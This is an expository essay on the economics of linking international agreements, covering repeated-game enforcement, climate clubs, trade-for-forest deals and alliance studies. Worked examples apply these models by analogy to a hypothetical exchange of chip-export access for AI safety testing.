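Economists usually model compliance as a game that the same governments play again in every period. A government that breaks the agreement makes a one-time gain *T*, the temptation, before the other side notices. Cooperation then ends, and from the next period on the government loses *L* per period compared with an agreement that both sides keep. It complies only if

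*T* ≤ *L* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*),

where the discount factor *δ* is today's value of one unit received in the next period. With *δ* = 0.8, a permanent loss of 1 per period is worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 today.

In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) treats the discount factor *δ* as a government's patience multiplied by the probability that the game continues. For example, if a government values next year's benefits at 96% of this year's and sees a one in six chance that the relationship will end within the year, *δ* is 0.96 × 5/6 = 0.8.

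Suppose a chip exporter and a chip importer have a trade agreement to keep tariffs on each other's goods low and, separately, a safety agreement to make their developers test new models before release. A government that raises its tariffs gains 2 once and then loses 2 per period. A government that lets its developers skip the tests gains 6, because they can release a powerful model months ahead of their rivals. It then loses only 1 per period when the other government lets its developers skip the tests too.

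| Agreement | Temptation | Loss per period | Discounted loss | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 2 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Safety alone | 6 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Trade and safety, pooled | 8 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Two safety agreements, pooled | 12 | 2 | 8 | No |

The safety agreement fails on its own because the temptation to cheat (6) exceeds the discounted loss (4). If the governments pool the two agreements, a breach of either one ends both. A government that intends to cheat may as well break both at once, which raises the temptation to 8. But the discounted loss rises to 12, so the pooled agreement holds. The trade agreement has 6 units of deterrence to spare, and the safety agreement needs only 2 of them. This gain does not depend on the parties exchanging concessions.

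The last row shows why linkage needs an issue with more deterrence than it requires on its own. If the governments pool the testing agreement with an equally tempting agreement on incident reporting, the punishment doubles, but so does the gain from cheating. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) derives the same result for firms that compete in several markets. If the firms and markets are all alike, threatening to answer a price cut in one market with a price war in all of them doesn't make high prices any easier to sustain, because a firm can also undercut its rival in every market at once.

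In the master's thesis *The scope of international agreements*, Vaaßen (2022) reports that Maggi's 2016 model extends this conclusion to negotiation and participation linkage. If two issues are alike and do not affect each other, none of the three forms of linkage is profitable. Bundling several hard-to-enforce AI safety promises would therefore not make them enforceable.

### Patience and dependence

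Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce. If *δ* rises to 0.95, a permanent loss of 1 per period is worth 19, and the safety agreement holds without a link to trade. But patience can also make the agreement harder to reach, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. In his model, states first bargain over the terms and then play the repeated game. A concession that brings one side 1 unit in every later period is now worth 19 instead of 4, so both sides have more reason to hold out for better terms.

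Deterrence also depends on how long each side expects to need the other. Suppose the importer is developing its own chips and sees a three in eight chance each year that it will stop needing the trade agreement. Its discount factor for trade falls to 0.96 × 5/8 = 0.6, at which a permanent loss of 1 per period has a present value of only 1.5. Its loss from ending trade falls to 3, while its loss from ending safety cooperation stays at 4. The pooled agreement fails because the total loss of 7 is less than the temptation of 8. The trade agreement would still hold alone, because the loss of 3 exceeds the temptation of 2. An exporter that links safety to chips may need to renegotiate well before the importer becomes self-sufficient.

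### Moving enforcement power and creating it

In the first example, the governments could support the safety agreement without changing the trade agreement. Limão considers governments that have already cut their tariffs as far as the threat of retaliation allows. If the temptation to break the trade agreement is 8 instead of 2, that agreement only just holds. Adding the safety agreement raises the total temptation to 14 but the total discounted loss only to 12, so the pool fails.

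The governments can make the pooled agreement hold by cutting tariffs less deeply. If a milder trade agreement has a temptation of 5 and a loss of 1.75 per period, the pooled temptation is 11 and the discounted loss is 2.75 × 4 = 11, which is just enough for the pool to hold. Each government gives up 0.25 per period on trade and gains 1 on safety, so it is better off overall, but people pay more for imported goods.

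Limão calls this a *reallocation* of enforcement. It occurs when the two policies are independent, such as car tariffs and whaling rules, and one is easier to enforce than the other. He suggests that tariff agreements are likely to be easier to enforce than environmental ones. A country outside a tariff agreement does not receive the lower tariffs, but it benefits when other countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Safety tests resemble emission cuts if they prevent accidents that would harm other countries. Linkage would then tend to strengthen safety commitments at the expense of free trade, which is what opponents of linkage in the WTO fear.

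Linkage can also *create* enforcement power, making both agreements stricter. Spagnolo (1999) finds in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* that this happens when the issues are substitutes, meaning that a gain on one makes a gain on the other less valuable to the government. Suppose two agreements each have a temptation of 5 and a loss of 1 per period. Neither holds alone, because the temptation of 5 exceeds the future losses, which are worth 4. If the issues were independent, pooling them would not help, because the combined temptation of 10 would still exceed the combined losses of 8.

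Now suppose a second windfall is worth less to a government than the first, so breaking both agreements brings it 8 instead of 10. Losing both agreements also hurts more than the two losses added together, because the government no longer has one to rely on when the other fails. If the loss is 2.2 per period, its discounted value is 8.8, which exceeds the gain of 8, and the pooled agreement holds. Spagnolo's companion paper, *On Interdependent Supergames*, shows that firms can sustain collusion in every market this way even when they could not sustain it in any single one.

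If the issues are complements, a first breach makes a second more attractive, and linkage reduces enforcement power. Spagnolo suggests that governments should then delegate the issues to separate, independent agencies. Signing separate treaties may not be enough, because the same government could still break both at once, while an agency responsible for only one treaty could not.

In Limão's model, two countries negotiate over issues that are already related, tariffs and a tax on polluting production in the same industry. If a government raises its car tariff, its car industry expands and pollutes more, and further pollution does more harm than before. Cutting the pollution tax is then less attractive, so breaking both promises brings the government less than the two separate gains combined. The punishment is also harsher, because more pollution crosses the border when the other country raises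 its tariff and cuts its tax together than when it does each separately. Limão calls these policies complements, whereas Spagnolo's rule refers to substitutes, but the two results agree because cheating means raising one policy (the tariff) and lowering the other (the tax), which reverses the label.

This result holds only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and the industries that compete with imports are not too powerful. A government that puts the profits of those industries first will value a tax cut more once a tariff has made the industries bigger. Limão adds that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement power for poor countries if they care little about the pollution.

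A similar argument may apply to AI. A government could promise not to subsidise its developers and to make them test their models. If it broke the first promise, the developers would grow and release more models, so skipping the tests would become more dangerous for its own citizens. Linking the two promises could then deter violations. But if the government cared mainly about the developers' profits, the subsidy would make it more eager to exempt them from testing. Nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

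Linking policies sometimes has no effect, even when the policies are related. Limão describes papers on such cases that the economist Josh Ederington wrote before his 2002 *Trade and Domestic Policy Linkage in International Agreements*. In one of Ederington's models, governments conflict only because each can use its market power to lower the price it pays for imports. Each has a tariff and a production tax, which can partly replace each other. Linking them does not change the outcome, because the tariff is already the most effective tool for dealing with this conflict.

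In another model, Ederington adds pollution that crosses borders and works out how patient governments must be to cooperate fully. They need the same patience under linked and separate agreements if they can only set policies for industries that compete with imports, but more under separate agreements if they can only set policies for export industries. Limão objects that governments have no reason to link if separate agreements already allow full cooperation. His own results also cover governments too impatient to cooperate fully under either arrangement, which he considers the realistic case.

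### False alarms and limits on punishment

Linkage makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose the exporter wrongly concludes that the importer has hidden a failed safety test. If the agreements are separate, the importer loses safety cooperation, worth 1 per period. If they are pooled, it also loses trade, for a total loss of 3 per period. Over all later periods, the importer loses 12 with pooled agreements and 4 with separate ones.

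Frequent false alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose a false alarm has a 10% chance of ending the pooled agreement in each period. Future benefits are then multiplied by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 per period, and the future of the agreement is worth 3 × 0.72 / 0.28, or about 7.7. This is less than the temptation of 8, so the agreement fails. The trade agreement on its own would have had a future worth 8, because tariffs are easy to observe. Linking trade to a safety promise that is difficult to check can therefore end a trade agreement that worked.

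A temporary punishment would limit the damage, but it may be too short to deter cheating. A government that gains 8 by cheating loses only about 7.1 if both agreements are suspended for four periods. It loses about 8.1 if they are suspended for five, which is just enough to deter it if false alarms are rare. The governments could also check a suspected breach before punishing it, if the suspected government admits inspectors.

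Another weakness of permanent punishment is that both governments would gain by restarting cooperation once it has ended, and a government that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating. Limão acknowledges this problem but expects it to reduce cooperation under linked and separate agreements alike. He leaves for later work the case where compliance with one agreement is easier to monitor than with the other, which would probably be true of tariffs and safety tests.

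The WTO allows retaliation across subjects but restricts it. Limão mentions a dispute over the European Union's banana policy in which Ecuador won permission to ignore some of its obligations to protect EU intellectual property. Chisik and Onder (2017) find that the WTO's limits on such cross-retaliation and its limits on the size of a punishment complement each other and permit greater trade liberalisation. A wider choice of punishments therefore does not always improve cooperation, even on trade itself.

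### Sanctions against free riders

Participation linkage targets free riders, states that stay out of a safety agreement but still benefit when other countries test their AI models. In 1997, the economist Scott Barrett examined whether trade sanctions can bring free riders into environmental agreements. The ozone treaty contains a threat of trade restrictions, and simulated climate clubs impose tariffs on non-members.

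Suppose joining a safety agreement would leave a country 3 units worse off. If the members stop selling chips to countries that stay out, the country would lose 5 units by not joining, so it prefers to join. The members can withhold chips from an outsider, but they can't stop it from benefiting from safer models.

When members sanction an outsider by refusing to sell to it, they lose those sales. If the agreement has many members, their loss is likely to be smaller, because they can sell to one another, and the outsider's loss is likely to be larger, because it has fewer suppliers left. An agreement might therefore fail with three members but attract almost every country with thirty, which is a reason to delay sanctions until enough countries have joined.

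According to Vaaßen, Maggi criticised Barrett's model because it does not fully explain how governments choose trade policies. It therefore cannot show how severe the best sanctions would be or how linkage would affect cooperation on trade. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, ask whether countries would vote, before talks begin, to link two issues. Linkage may reduce free riding, but a country that votes for it gives up the chance to join only the agreement it likes.

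### When a tie-in rule helps or blocks a global agreement

Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, distinguish linkage, in which countries may choose to combine issues, from a tie-in rule, which forbids agreements on a single issue. In their model, three identical countries can cooperate on trade, pollution or both. They examine whether an agreement covering all three countries and both issues would survive when countries can respond to another's departure. Agreements are binding once signed, so countries cannot cheat.

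The table gives two of their four numerical examples. Imports make up 63% of the demand for traded goods in example A and 10% in example B. The examples also differ in how pollution damage responds to emissions. In each pair of payoffs, the first is for the country that leaves and the second is for each of the other two countries.

| Arrangement | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on both issues | (0.722, 0.722) | (0.907, 0.907) |
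| One leaves the pollution agreement only | (0.742, 0.697) | (0.936, 0.867) |
| One leaves both, and the others keep both | (0.642, 0.695) | (0.923, 0.866) |
| One leaves both, and the others keep trade only | (0.607, 0.692) | (0.859, 0.868) |
| All three keep trade only | (0.696, 0.696) | (0.870, 0.870) |
| Nobody cooperates | (0.656, 0.656) | (0.863, 0.863) |

In example A, the tie-in rule keeps countries in the pollution agreement. Without it, a country can leave that agreement, continue to trade freely and raise its payoff from 0.722 to 0.742. The other two could respond by ending their own pollution cuts, but each one's payoff would fall from 0.697 to 0.696, so they do not. With the rule, a country that left the pollution agreement would also have to leave the trade agreement, and its payoff would fall to 0.642.

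In example B, the same rule makes the global agreement collapse. Trade matters little here, so a country can leave both agreements and raise its payoff from 0.907 to 0.923. Without the rule, the other two countries would respond by dropping their pollution agreement and keeping their trade agreement, which raises their payoffs from 0.866 to 0.868. The country that left would then get only 0.859, so it would not leave. Under the rule, the other two must keep both agreements, for 0.866, or give up both, for 0.863. They keep both, and the country that left benefits from their pollution cuts without making its own.

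Without the rule, the country in example B might also leave only the pollution agreement, which would give it 0.936. The others would then stop cooperating on pollution, but all three would continue to cooperate on trade. This gives every country 0.870, so leaving is again not worthwhile.

Conconi and Perroni repeated the calculation for 190 combinations of the import share and the response of pollution damage. The tie-in rule changed whether the global agreement was stable in 37% of them, making it stable in 90% of those cases and unstable in 10%. These percentages are shares of assumed combinations, so they are not the odds that a real rule would work. The results also depend on how countries bargain within an agreement. Under the Nash bargaining solution without payments between countries, the rule has no effect in either example.

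They conclude that a tie-in rule is more likely to help with environmental problems that are small compared with the stakes in trade, and more likely to hinder progress on large ones such as climate change. By analogy, a rule that no state may trade chips freely without adopting safety tests would work best if the tests were cheap and the chips were essential. It could backfire if one important country could do without the chips. The remaining members might value trade with each other too much to threaten to stop their own tests, and the outsider would benefit from those tests.

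A tie-in can also make it harder to leave only part of a deal. Vaaßen describes a 2022 model by Van Long and colleagues in which countries sign first and learn later how much each issue is worth to them. A country that has signed a pooled agreement must then keep or leave all of it. If trade turns out to be worth 3 to the country and safety is worth −1, it stays, although it would have left a separate safety agreement. If trade is worth 1 and safety is worth −3, it leaves both, and it and its partner lose a trade agreement that it wanted to keep.

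Van Long and colleagues find that countries prefer a pooled agreement only under restrictive conditions. Vaaßen adds shocks that affect both countries at once, such as a worldwide turn towards protectionism, and finds that they make pooling less attractive. These results may help explain why governments keep most subjects in separate treaties, although much of the theory favours linkage.

### Keeping access difficult for outsiders

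A government that offers better trade terms as a reward has an interest in keeping its ordinary terms bad. In a 2007 paper that Vaaßen summarises, Limão examined this problem in the case of a large economy that signs a trade agreement with a smaller one to obtain cooperation on a non-trade issue. The large economy gains from that cooperation and from keeping its tariffs on non-members high. The smaller economy does not necessarily gain, even though it pays lower tariffs than non-members.

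Suppose a large economy charges everyone a 10% tariff. It offers one partner tariff-free access in return for new labour laws, which would cost the partner as much as a 7% tariff. The partner accepts because the laws would cost it less than the 10% tariff. If the large economy later cut its tariff to 2% for everyone, the partner would have no reason to keep the laws, so the large economy leaves the tariff at 10%. Non-members continue to pay it, and the partner is worse off than it would have been with a 2% tariff for everyone and no new laws.

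The same incentive could arise with chips, although this is an inference from a model of tariffs. Suppose an exporter gives countries that adopt safety tests immediate access and makes all other buyers wait a year for a licence. If the exporter shortened the wait to a month, its offer would be worth much less, and fewer countries would change their laws to get it. The exporter therefore has a reason to keep the wait longer than its own security requires. Counting only the gains to the exporter and its partners would leave out the harm to everyone else.

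Keeping outsiders waiting for licences may also cost the exporter more than a high tariff would. A tariff brings in revenue, whereas refusing a licence can lose a sale and send the customer to a rival chipmaker. The exporter loses little while chips are scarce, because it can sell the same chips to someone else, but refusing licences costs more once supply catches up with demand.

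## What simulations and laboratory experiments show

The payoffs in the preceding examples are hypothetical. Economists have estimated payoffs from data on trade, output and pollution, and used them to calculate what self-interested governments would agree to. These simulations concern forests and carbon emissions, so they apply to a chips-for-safety deal only by analogy. Laboratory experiments instead test whether people find the package deals that would benefit them.

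### Trading lower tariffs for forest protection

Abrego, Perroni and colleagues (1999), in *Trade and Environment: Bargaining Outcomes from Linked Negotiations*, divided the world into two regions, North and South. The 22 countries in the South, including Brazil, Indonesia and India, hold 82% of the world's tropical forest. The North is the rest of the world, led by the rich countries of the OECD. In 1990, the North's economy was about 15 times as large as the South's.

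In the model, Southern producers use up forest, especially when they make goods for trade. Each region chooses a tariff, and the South can also tax the use of its forests. The economists started from 1990 data and projected both economies 100 years ahead. They assumed that continued deforestation would do damage that the North values at 10% of its income. People in the South are poorer, so the model sets their valuation of the forest at about 4% of the North's.

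If the talks fail, the regions fight a trade war. The table compares this disagreement point with three possible deals, each calculated using the Nash bargaining solution. The forest tax is a percentage of the damage that deforestation causes. Gains and losses are percentages of each region's GDP, with the North first in each pair.

| Outcome | Tariffs | Forest tax | Gain over a trade war | Change from open trade |
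|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade war | 500%, 101% | 0.4% | 0, 0 | +0.27, −8.89 |
| Deal on trade only | 254%, 0% | 0.4% | 0.57, 2.54 | +0.84, −6.35 |
| Deal on trade and forests | 0%, 48% | 54% | 6.53, 6.87 | +6.79, −2.02 |
| The same deal with cash payments | 0%, 0% | 100% | 6.62, 14.00 | +6.89, +5.11 |

Adding forests to the trade talks benefits both regions. The South's gain rises from 2.54% to 6.87% because it can now offer something the North wants enough to abolish its tariff in return. The North's gain is similar as a percentage but about eight times as large in money.

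The last column compares each outcome with a world with no tariffs and no forest tax, which Abrego and colleagues consider closer to the situation in the early 1990s. On that comparison, the linked deal leaves the South 2.02% worse off. The South gains from linkage only if the alternative is a trade war or a trade deal that leaves high Northern tariffs in place. A Southern government that thought the North was bluffing would have had good reason to refuse the linked talks. Similarly, an importer that already buys chips may lose from a deal it accepts under threat.

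### Why cash would suit the weaker side better

Cash payments double the South's gain relative to a trade war and hardly change the North's. They also turn the South's loss relative to open trade into a gain of 5.11%.

Without cash payments, the North compensates the South for protecting forests by cutting its own tariff. Once that tariff reaches zero, the North provides the rest of the compensation by letting the South keep a 48% tariff on Northern goods. This is wasteful because the South's tariff also prevents trade that would have benefited both regions. In return, the South taxes forest use at only about half of the damage it causes. If the North can compensate the South in cash, the regions can abolish both tariffs and tax forest use at the full damage.

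The deal with cash still links trade and the environment. Abrego and colleagues point out that without an environmental agreement, zero tariffs would not be the best outcome even if the regions could pay each other. Their comparison therefore suggests that the weaker side should ask for money within the package rather than for separate talks, although governments rarely make such payments.

Chip licences are also goods rather than money, so an exporter can trade them for safety tests only until the importer has all the chips it can use. After that, the exporter would have to offer something else. An importer that needs to build a testing laboratory and train inspectors might prefer a grant for this to another 10,000 chips.

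The results also depend on how easily buyers can replace imports with domestic goods. If replacement is easier than the model assumes, the linked deal protects less forest and can leave the South worse off than a deal on trade alone. If it is harder, the regions can tax nearly all of the damage without cash payments. By analogy, an importer would accept stricter safety standards in exchange for chips with few substitutes than for chips it could soon make itself.

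The direction of Abrego and colleagues' results is more informative than the percentages, which depend on a choice of numbers they call "heroic". They extrapolated the value of the forest from an estimate of what Americans would pay to protect it, and they capped the North's tariff at 500% to avoid numerical problems. They also assumed that the South would negotiate as a single bloc and that both sides would carry out the deal. If only the threat of retaliation enforced the deal, the regions could not sustain a fully efficient agreement without cash payments, whether or not they linked the issues. The economists add that developing countries might lose more from weaker WTO rules on non-discrimination than they would gain from linked talks.

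Cash is also harder to use when many governments negotiate. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives the example of three regions that share a surplus of 300 and decide by majority. They might first agree on 100 each, but two of them could then agree on 110 each and leave 80 for the third, which could make one of those two a better offer. If the regions can divide the surplus however they like, no agreement is stable. Nordhaus therefore excluded payments between countries from his simulations and used tariffs instead.

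### Penalty tariffs in a climate club

Nordhaus simulated a club whose members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target. Members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted to produce them. The club is therefore a form of participation linkage.

Without such a penalty, each country has little reason to act. In a simple version of the model, a country that considers only its own interests sets a carbon price of

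*τ* = *θγ*,

where *γ* is the worldwide damage from one ton of carbon dioxide and *θ* is the country's share of world output. If there are ten equal countries and the damage is $25, each country sets a price of $2.50. Two or three of them could agree on a higher price, but larger groups would fall apart, because each member would do better as a free rider.

The full model has 15 regions and uses 2011 data. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of four target prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. In each, he set the target price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions and searched for a group of members that no set of countries would want to join or leave. The table gives some of the results.

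| Target price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | 2.9 on average, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | 3.9 on average, with no stable membership |

Nordhaus also started one set of simulations with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no penalty for staying out. All of those simulations ended with no cooperation.

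His example of the United States shows how a tariff creates the incentive to join. If all other high-income countries had joined a club with a $25 carbon price but no tariff, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. Adding a 4% tariff would cost it $15.6 billion as an outsider and bring it $36.7 billion as a member, since it could then tax imports from the remaining outsiders. With these effects included, the United States would be $44.1 billion better off joining than staying out.

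Most of that incentive, $36.7 billion, is the benefit of imposing tariffs on others. Without it, joining would still be better, but only by $7.4 billion. Refusing chip licences brings no such benefit, so a chip club would have to rely almost entirely on the harm of being excluded.

Tariffs stop working when the target carbon price is too high. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, but the tariff costs a country outside the agreement the same amount whatever that price is. At medium tariff rates, the global average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. A group of chip exporters could make the same mistake by demanding a year of testing before each release when a month would have persuaded nearly every importer to join.

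The club benefits some countries more than others. Across all combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% of cases, the United States in 70%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. In 12% of cases, regions ended up worse off than they would have been without a club. The main losers were South Africa and Eurasia, whose industries emit a lot of carbon. Countries would also disagree about the target carbon price. When worldwide damage was $25 per ton, South Africa preferred a price of $9, China $14 and the European Union $38. All regions preferred a modest club to none. This included some that would stay out, because they would gain more from other countries' emissions cuts than they would lose from a low tariff.

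Nordhaus presented the simulations as an extended example, not a specific proposal. In them, damage rises steadily with emissions. He notes that a catastrophic threshold would change the problem, since many combinations of national efforts could keep emissions below it. An agreement might then survive one country leaving but not changes by several at once. This caveat matters for AI if the main danger is a single disaster that one untested model could cause.

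### Retaliation and later revisions

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. His club treaty would amend international trade law to allow the penalty tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. A large country might ignore such a rule, particularly if it had never agreed to it.

In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) model 18 industries in 13 countries, the European Union and five other regions, using data mostly from 2014. A founding group moves first, and each remaining country then decides whether to join. Members trade freely with each other and charge outsiders the trade taxes that benefit members most. Outsiders can retaliate with trade taxes.

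A club founded by the European Union and the United States could set a carbon price of up to $53 per ton and still bring in every country, which would reduce global emissions by 18.6%. If China were also a founder, the price could rise to $89 and the reduction to 28.0%. That is 68% of the reduction possible under the best worldwide carbon price, compared with about 45% for the club founded by the European Union and the United States, and 33% for one founded by the European Union alone.

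Retaliation therefore does not have to defeat a club. However, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour chose the highest carbon price at which every country would still join, so universal membership is built into their design and is not a prediction about clubs in general. Their penalties can also exceed the 10% that Nordhaus tested. The result that applies most directly to chips is the importance of the founders. A club that left out a major alternative supplier would have much less leverage over importers.

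They also simulated tariffs based on the carbon content of imports, which an exporting country could not avoid by joining a club. These achieved only 3.4% of the emissions reduction possible with the best worldwide carbon price. One reason is that the tariffs depend on the average emissions of a whole industry, so a single firm cannot lower its tariff by polluting less. A surcharge on all chips sold to a country would have the same defect if developers there had to pay it whether or not they tested their models. In another global simulation, Thierfelder and her co-authors found that the European Union's carbon tariffs would not reduce global emissions, because exporters could sell to other countries instead.

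Iverson (2024) simulated a climate club that asks less of reluctant countries. The United States and the European Union form a first tier and set a carbon price at 60% of the worldwide damage. All other countries form a second tier and must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. This gives the first tier more reason to raise its price, because doing so also raises the price in the second tier. Emission cuts are four and a half times as large as without coordination, but only a third of the efficient level. Such results depend heavily on their inputs, and Iverson revised these figures after correcting an error in the calibration.

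### Whether countries would impose the penalty

These simulations assume that club members will impose the penalties. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2018), Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from Nordhaus's figures that linkage may produce full cooperation, partial cooperation or no benefit, depending on the tariff and the damage from carbon. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022), they compare two cases, one in which each country decides alone whether to link and one in which countries commit themselves through an agreement. They show that deciding alone leads, at best, to a coordination game, in which the players may not reach the better outcome.

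Suppose two countries export chips to a buyer that refuses safety tests. An exporter that keeps selling gets 0. If both stop, the buyer adopts the tests and each exporter gains 3. If only one stops, it loses 2 in sales and the buyer still refuses the tests. Both stopping and both continuing are stable outcomes. An exporter will stop only if it thinks the other is at least 40% likely to stop too.

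The situation is worse if an exporter that keeps selling can take over its rival's orders. If those orders are worth 4, each exporter does better by selling even when it expects the other to stop, so the penalty fails. A binding agreement between the exporters could solve both problems, but they would have to negotiate it before they could offer the buyer a credible choice.

### Package deals in the laboratory

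The bargaining models in the earlier sections assume that negotiators find the best package. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment where participants had to settle both a price and which issues their agreement would cover. They often agreed on the efficient set of issues, even though they lacked information about individual issues. Good agreements depended heavily on a rule that let participants negotiate the issues together and make deals on bundles.

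This supports package deals in a way a simulation cannot, because real people had to find the bundles. It also suggests that negotiators may not need Jackson and Sonnenschein's elaborate reporting rules to do reasonably well. But the participants could adjust a price to make a bundle acceptable, so their task was more like the forest deal with cash than the one without. Two governments that could exchange only chip licences and testing laws would have fewer ways to compensate each other.

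Laboratory negotiators are usually students playing for small sums. They do not have to get their agreement through a legislature, and they cannot secretly train a dangerous model after promising to test it. These experiments can therefore show whether bundling issues helps people reach a good agreement, but not whether governments would ratify or obey it.

More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but it could also hurt participants by encouraging them to take more risks. In a chip negotiation, an importer that learned how much the exporter feared untested models might hold out for a larger shipment and end up with no deal.

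## What statistical studies of past agreements show

Records of past agreements can show whether governments signed a linked deal and sometimes whether they complied with it. Because governments choose whether to link issues, and linkage is not assigned at random, researchers have to find linked and unlinked negotiations that are otherwise alike. The main studies cover military alliances, farm trade, human rights and the environment, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

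### Trade offers in alliance talks

A list of signed treaties cannot show whether linkage helps states agree. Suppose a historian finds 45 alliance treaties, 30 of which followed an offer to add trade terms. Either of these two histories would leave that record:

| History | Talks with a trade offer | Resulting treaties | Talks without one | Resulting treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
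| B | 80 | 30 (38%) | 20 | 15 (75%) |

Histories A and B differ only in their failed talks, yet talks with a trade offer succeed twice as often as other talks in A and half as often in B.

Poast collected data on failed talks for European alliances between 1860 and 1945 and added them to an existing database of alliance treaties. He then used matching to compare negotiations in which someone offered to link trade with similar ones in which nobody did. He found that trade offers substantially increased the probability of agreement. In his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, he estimated the increase at 36 percentage points, which would raise a 40% chance of agreement to 76%.

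Matching can only account for differences that a researcher can measure. A government might offer trade when it senses that a treaty is close, and the estimate would then overstate the offer's effect because the agreement was coming anyway. It might instead save the offer for talks that are going badly, in which case the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-7*, discuss Poast's later book on why alliance talks fail. The book's statistical sample covers negotiations from 1815 to 1945 that involved at least one European state and no more than five participants. Poast argues that talks usually succeed when the parties' war plans are compatible and are likely to fail when the plans conflict, especially if the parties have attractive alternatives to the alliance. Tongfi Kim, one of the reviewers, notes that the theory can accommodate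 economic side payments, especially when the plans conflict but the parties lack attractive alternatives. By analogy, an offer of chips would matter most to an importer that disagrees with the exporter about safety but has no good second supplier.

The sample contains only states that had begun to negotiate, so it cannot show whether an offer of chips would persuade a government that refuses to discuss AI safety to start negotiating.

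Kim also doubts Poast's claim that the period before 1945 is a better guide to this century than most of the Cold War is. Alliances since 1945 have more often paired a strong state with a weak one, and the end of colonial empires may have changed the relationship between trade and alliances. Kim adds that a state desperate for an alliance will probably propose something close to its partner's plans, so the two may look more compatible than they are. An importer desperate for chips could similarly claim to share the exporter's worries about AI.

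*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis, 2004) examines American farm trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. Both opened their agricultural markets further when an institution tied agricultural and industrial issues together. Davis explains that a broader agenda raises the stakes, which helps a government overcome opposition at home, and that the institution makes the link more credible. For instance, a car exporter that would lose from failed talks has a reason to lobby for concessions on beef. Data-centre operators waiting for chips could similarly press a legislature that is reluctant to pass an AI testing law.

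### Whether linked treaties are more reliable

States can sign an alliance and soon break it. Kim gives the example of Bulgaria and Serbia, which formed an alliance in February 1912 and were at war with each other by June 1913. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) therefore examines whether linkage makes states more likely to keep their promises.

*Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, by Poast, compares buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions with buffer states in other alliances. Buffer states lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. They are a hard case for linkage because they are prone to invasion, so other states hesitate to promise to defend them and may abandon them later. The buffer states with trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often and suffered fewer attacks by third parties. Their allies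 also committed fewer opportunistic violations of the treaties.

Poast infers that if linkage helps buffer states, it should help in nearly any context. The comparison can't support so broad a conclusion, because an ally that agrees to trade terms may already have had a stronger interest in the buffer state's survival and might have kept its promise without those terms. Buffer states are a harder test of linkage because they face greater danger, but that does not remove this difference between allies.

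### Human rights and environmental clauses

A safety clause is useful only if it changes what the importer and its developers do. In 2005, the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton examined the equivalent question for human rights by comparing trade agreements that make benefits conditional on respect for human rights with agreements that only declare principles. Governments that joined conditional agreements often became less repressive, while the declarations made no systematic difference. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* groups this work with other research that emphasises credible commitments. On this view, promising market access in return for better conduct has little effect unless the partner believes that access depends on its conduct.

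Research on environmental clauses supports a similar conclusion. Lee describes a 2017 study in which Ida Bastiaens and Evgeny Postnikov found that partners of the United States strengthened their environmental standards more quickly because the United States was committed to strict, punitive enforcement. However, stronger standards do not guarantee better results, because a government can ban illegal logging without enforcing the ban, or require safety tests without hiring anyone who can interpret the results.

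Formal enforcement powers do not convince everyone that a clause will work. Lee collected the positions of 32 environmental groups on American trade agreements from 2002 to 2023. Groups with extensive ties to intergovernmental organisations were consistently more willing to support the agreements. This was still true after Lee accounted for the design of each agreement and for each group's revenue, campaign donations and access to politicians. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth, two large environmental groups, were reluctant to endorse the agreement with Peru, even though the US government had committed to include seven multilateral environmental agreements in all future trade deals.

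Lee's explanation is that many linked agreements rely on outsiders to report violations. A group with contacts in an international organisation can use the organisation to get information about compliance and press for enforcement. A group without such contacts has to find violations itself and persuade its own government to act. Lee compares two groups that campaigned against illegal logging in the 2010s. The Environmental Investigation Agency had extensive ties to the relevant organisations and supported trade deals more than the Sierra Club did.

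These data measure confidence in linkage, not its effect on forests. They are still relevant to chips-for-safety deals, because an exporter's legislature might ask outside experts whether a testing clause is worth a concession. Experts with no independent information about foreign developers would have little reason to say that it is.

### Threats and rewards in EU tariff preferences

The European Union attaches conditions to its tariff preferences. It threatens to withdraw the standard tariff cuts, known as the Generalised System of Preferences (GSP), and offers deeper cuts as a reward under a second scheme, GSP+.

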